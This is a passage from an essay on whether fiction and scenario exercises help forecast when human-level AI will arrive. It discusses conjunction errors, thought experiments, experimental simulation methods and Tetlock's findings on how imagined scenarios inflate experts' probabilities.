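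*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution report on how policymakers use fictional scenarios about AI, notes that writers forget how long the United States takes to buy, test and validate a military AI system before deploying it. If those steps take four years, a system deployed in 2031 has to be ordered by 2027. If the story puts the order later, the writer can move the date, explain how the government hurried, or accept that the story doesn't work.

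In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, participants had to respond to an imaginary smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash over policy. Those lessons were useful regardless of how likely an attack was or when one might come. The exercise tested a plan against a possible event, which is different from forecasting the event.

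Montgomery and Nelson call this kind of thinking "possibilistic", meaning that it focuses on an event's effects and sets aside its probability. They recommend it when probabilities are unknown or so small that people round them to zero. But they warn that planners revert to treating the scenario as likely, particularly if they have only one. According to the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, whom they cite, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. She argues that these scenarios led planners to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely.

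Montgomery and Nelson propose keeping scenarios sober through a "minimal rewrite of the future", with no heroic assumptions about technology or organisations. The rule depends on a judgement about what counts as heroic. Their example in 2020 was the assumption that humanity would soon reach the singularity. Lifland and his colleagues forecast in their November 2026 update that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That falls short of a singularity, but a planner who had applied the rule strictly in 2020 might have rejected scenarios that forecasters now consider likely.

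Passing a consistency check does not make a story probable, because a story can avoid every contradiction and still depend on a long run of good luck. Suppose a scenario leads to human-level AI by 2030 in ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. A reader who finds each step plausible may feel that the ending is about as likely as any single step, which is the conjunction fallacy again.

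It would be just as wrong to conclude that human-level AI has an 11% chance of arriving by 2030. Some of the ten steps may be unnecessary, such as a leak to a newspaper or a theft by a foreign government. AI could also arrive by routes nobody has written about. If it has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 even when the chain breaks somewhere, the total is

0.11 + (0.89 × 0.30) ≈ 0.38.

Most of the outcome's 38% probability comes from futures that are not in the story. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the story's steps and gets 11% has calculated the probability of one plot, and is wrong to treat it as the probability of the outcome.

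Yudkowsky distrusts stories, but he has also criticised this kind of multiplication, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But people who break an outcome into stages often forget that someone who has passed five of them is probably stronger than they had thought, and so more likely to pass the sixth.

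### Thought experiments and simulated futures

Philosophers also draw conclusions from invented situations, and few people object. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The probability of this happening doesn't matter, because the purpose is to test a principle, such as that one should always save the greater number.

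De Smedt and De Cruz argue that speculative fiction uses the same mental abilities as thought experiments and has some advantages over them. A thought experiment such as the trolley problem leaves out most of the context, and its readers usually feel nothing for the people on the track. A story supplies details and draws the reader in. In an episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, the leaders of a fleet of human survivors suspect that their pursuers are tracking a passenger ship, and destroy it with 1,345 people who may still be aboard. Nearly 48,000 others survive. As in the trolley problem, some people are sacrificed to save more, but viewers also see the guilt afterwards.

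Supporters of using fiction in forecasts think it combines creativity with practical detail. People tend to picture the near future concretely but without much creativity, and the distant future creatively but without much practical detail. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, for example, soldiers return from a few months in space to find that centuries have passed on Earth, and have to cope with unfamiliar food prices as well as new sexual customs.

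The comparison with thought experiments supports using fiction only for conditional questions, about what would follow if something were the case. A novel may help a reader think about what people would owe to a conscious machine, or whether a government could control one. But like a thought experiment, it provides no evidence of how likely such a machine is or when one will exist, so the comparison doesn't justify using fiction to forecast a date.

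Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues that writing fiction is itself a way of doing philosophy, and notes that philosophers who discuss fiction concentrate on finished, published works. The scenario writers' defence suggests something similar. The writer discovers that a system must be ordered by 2027 because she has to make the plot work, and if she fixes the problem well, her readers may never notice it. A forecaster might therefore learn more from writing a bad scenario than from reading a good one. Yudkowsky would probably agree on this point, since he thought the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations was that it stops people from using their own.

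Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, replace the story with an experiment. They quote a remark passed on by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". In their method, researchers simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it and measure what they do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock phone app, virtual reality or a robot that a hidden person controls.

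Experiments can measure attitudes toward machines that a novelist could only guess. In a well-known example, the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other studies found that people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

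Rahwan and colleagues name three ways such an experiment can mislead. Participants may not behave as real users will. The technology may also develop differently than expected. Early surveys, for example, asked about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds, but it has not been developed for that purpose. Finally, society may change, as when COVID made people more willing to accept care robots. The researchers add that participants who read only a short description may fill in the rest from science fiction they know, so the method does not entirely avoid the influence of the fiction it is meant to replace.

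To limit these problems, they advise experimenters to choose technologies that have at least reached a small-scale prototype, and to study their immediate and moderate effects. Experimenters therefore have to judge whether a technology is close before they start, and can't get its arrival date from the results. The method can still help forecast dates that depend partly on people's willingness to use a technology, such as when most people will ride in self-driving cars, because an experiment can investigate that willingness. A forecast of when a laboratory will build human-level AI depends much less on the public's reactions.

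### Scenario exercises among forecasters

Several researchers have tested how working through scenarios affects people's later judgements. The studies described here measured probabilities, ranges and confidence, which are closer to beliefs about timelines than most of what researchers have measured in readers of fiction. But the scenarios were not novels, and none of the studies asked when a technology would arrive.

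The most worrying result comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' predictions. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, open-minded and self-critical experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", consistently did better overall than "hedgehogs", who hold rigidly to one doctrine. The economist Bryan Caplan described an exception on Econlib (2006). Tetlock had experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

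The experts had raised their estimates for each future they imagined without lowering them enough for the others. They also gave more probability to events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. Foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the worst affected, presumably because they could think of plausible details for almost any story. Hedgehogs dismissed the strange scenarios and fared better.

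Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would not restore the experts' original judgement. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 90% chance of staying united and a 10% chance of breaking up, then imagines a break-up in detail and raises its chance to 68% without changing the first figure. Rescaling gives 57% and 43%, which still makes a break-up more than four times as likely as she first thought.

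In a more encouraging study, reported in 1993, the scenario-planning specialist Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast to show how sure they were. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students widened their ranges after using scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, although widening a range does not in itself make a forecast more accurate.

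The two results may come from the same mental process. In both studies, people who imagined unusual futures took them more seriously. But Tetlock's experts gave each outcome a separate probability and did not have to lower one when they raised another, so their totals could exceed 100%. Schoemaker's students gave a single range, so taking an extreme outcome more seriously only meant widening it. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

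The forecasters' starting points probably mattered as well. Taking other outcomes more seriously helps someone who is too sure of one, but it can only worsen probabilities that are already sensible. The probabilities Tetlock's experts first gave added up to nearly 100%, and his foxes were already used to considering alternatives, so they did not need more imagination.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2050, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. She then reads a vivid scenario for each outcome. If asked about each one separately, she may now answer 35%, 60% and 45%, which add up to 140%. If asked instead for the range of years in which she expects human-level AI, she may widen 2030–2050 to 2027–2075. Researchers who asked her only about 2030 would record a rise of 15 points and miss that her other two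 estimates had also risen.

Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek in which psychology students forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group, the opposite of what Schoemaker found. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker's study had no control group or because his students had chosen familiar subjects.

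They then ran their own studies with transport executives, government planners and other specialists, who judged whether American agencies should invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In one study, 55% of the judgements changed after the experts worked with several scenarios, and in another almost 70% did. Yet overall confidence hardly changed, averaging 0.811 before and 0.814 afterwards in the second study. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, so some of the individual changes may have come from the day's discussion or from answering twice.

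The results after a single scenario are more relevant to someone who has just read one novel. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, which the experts discussed in a group before they saw the others. Although they knew there were other scenarios, the experts came to favour an investment more if it proved useful in their own scenario and less if it did not. How sure they had been beforehand also affected how much they changed.

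Training might reduce the errors that imagining scenarios can cause. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, some participants learned to imagine more futures, but also to avoid incoherent scenarios and to keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

### Asking the author for a forecast

A reader who wants a date from a novelist can look for one the novelist has stated outside the novel, but philosophers disagree about whether the novel itself can count as testimony. A philosopher writing on the blog Aesthetics for Birds argues that it can, because readers of a given genre assume that the fictional world resembles the real one in certain respects, and a writer can use that assumption to tell them something true. For example, someone who has never been to London may properly learn from a realistic novel that the Thames runs through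 it. Others reply that knowing a work is fiction is itself a reason not to believe what is in it, unless the reader has another reason to trust it.

Even if fiction can inform some forecasts, the year in which a story's machine becomes conscious is weak evidence of when that will happen. Readers of a thriller set in 2030 expect the rivers to be in the right place, but they don't expect the central invention to be real or to arrive by that year, because the genre allows writers to make up both the technology and its date.

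An author's separately stated forecast is better evidence of what the author expects than the date in a story. Vinge's novel and his essay gave dates for the singularity about two centuries apart, and only the essay told readers what he expected. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than its main authors' median forecasts when it came out. A reader can weigh an author's stated forecast as she would any expert's, by asking what the author knows and how accurate the author's earlier forecasts were. If the forecast rests on public data she has already taken into account, she shouldn't count that data twice.

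She can still use the novel if she writes down her own probabilities before opening it. Afterwards she can list any route or obstacle she had overlooked, check whether the steps fit into the time available, and estimate each addition from other sources. If she makes her revised probabilities for all the periods, including "never", add up to 100%, she will also catch the error that Tetlock's experts made. Professional futurists make a similar distinction. *Dipping into science fiction to create more nuanced forecasts*, from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, recommends fiction as a source of fresh ideas but says that futurists can't treat it like their other evidence.

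Yudkowsky and Dai agree that people wrongly treat films as observations of the future. They disagree about whether a careful reader can use the ideas and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky thinks that fictional images quickly replace people's own thinking, and that the damage is hard to undo even with deliberate effort. Dai asks whether people could learn to pick out the insights. Tetlock's foxes suggest that this would be hard, because they were careful and knew their subject but did worse than the dogmatists. However, they estimated probabilities straight after imagining the futures, without a rule to keep the total at 100%, and a reader with such a rule might do better.
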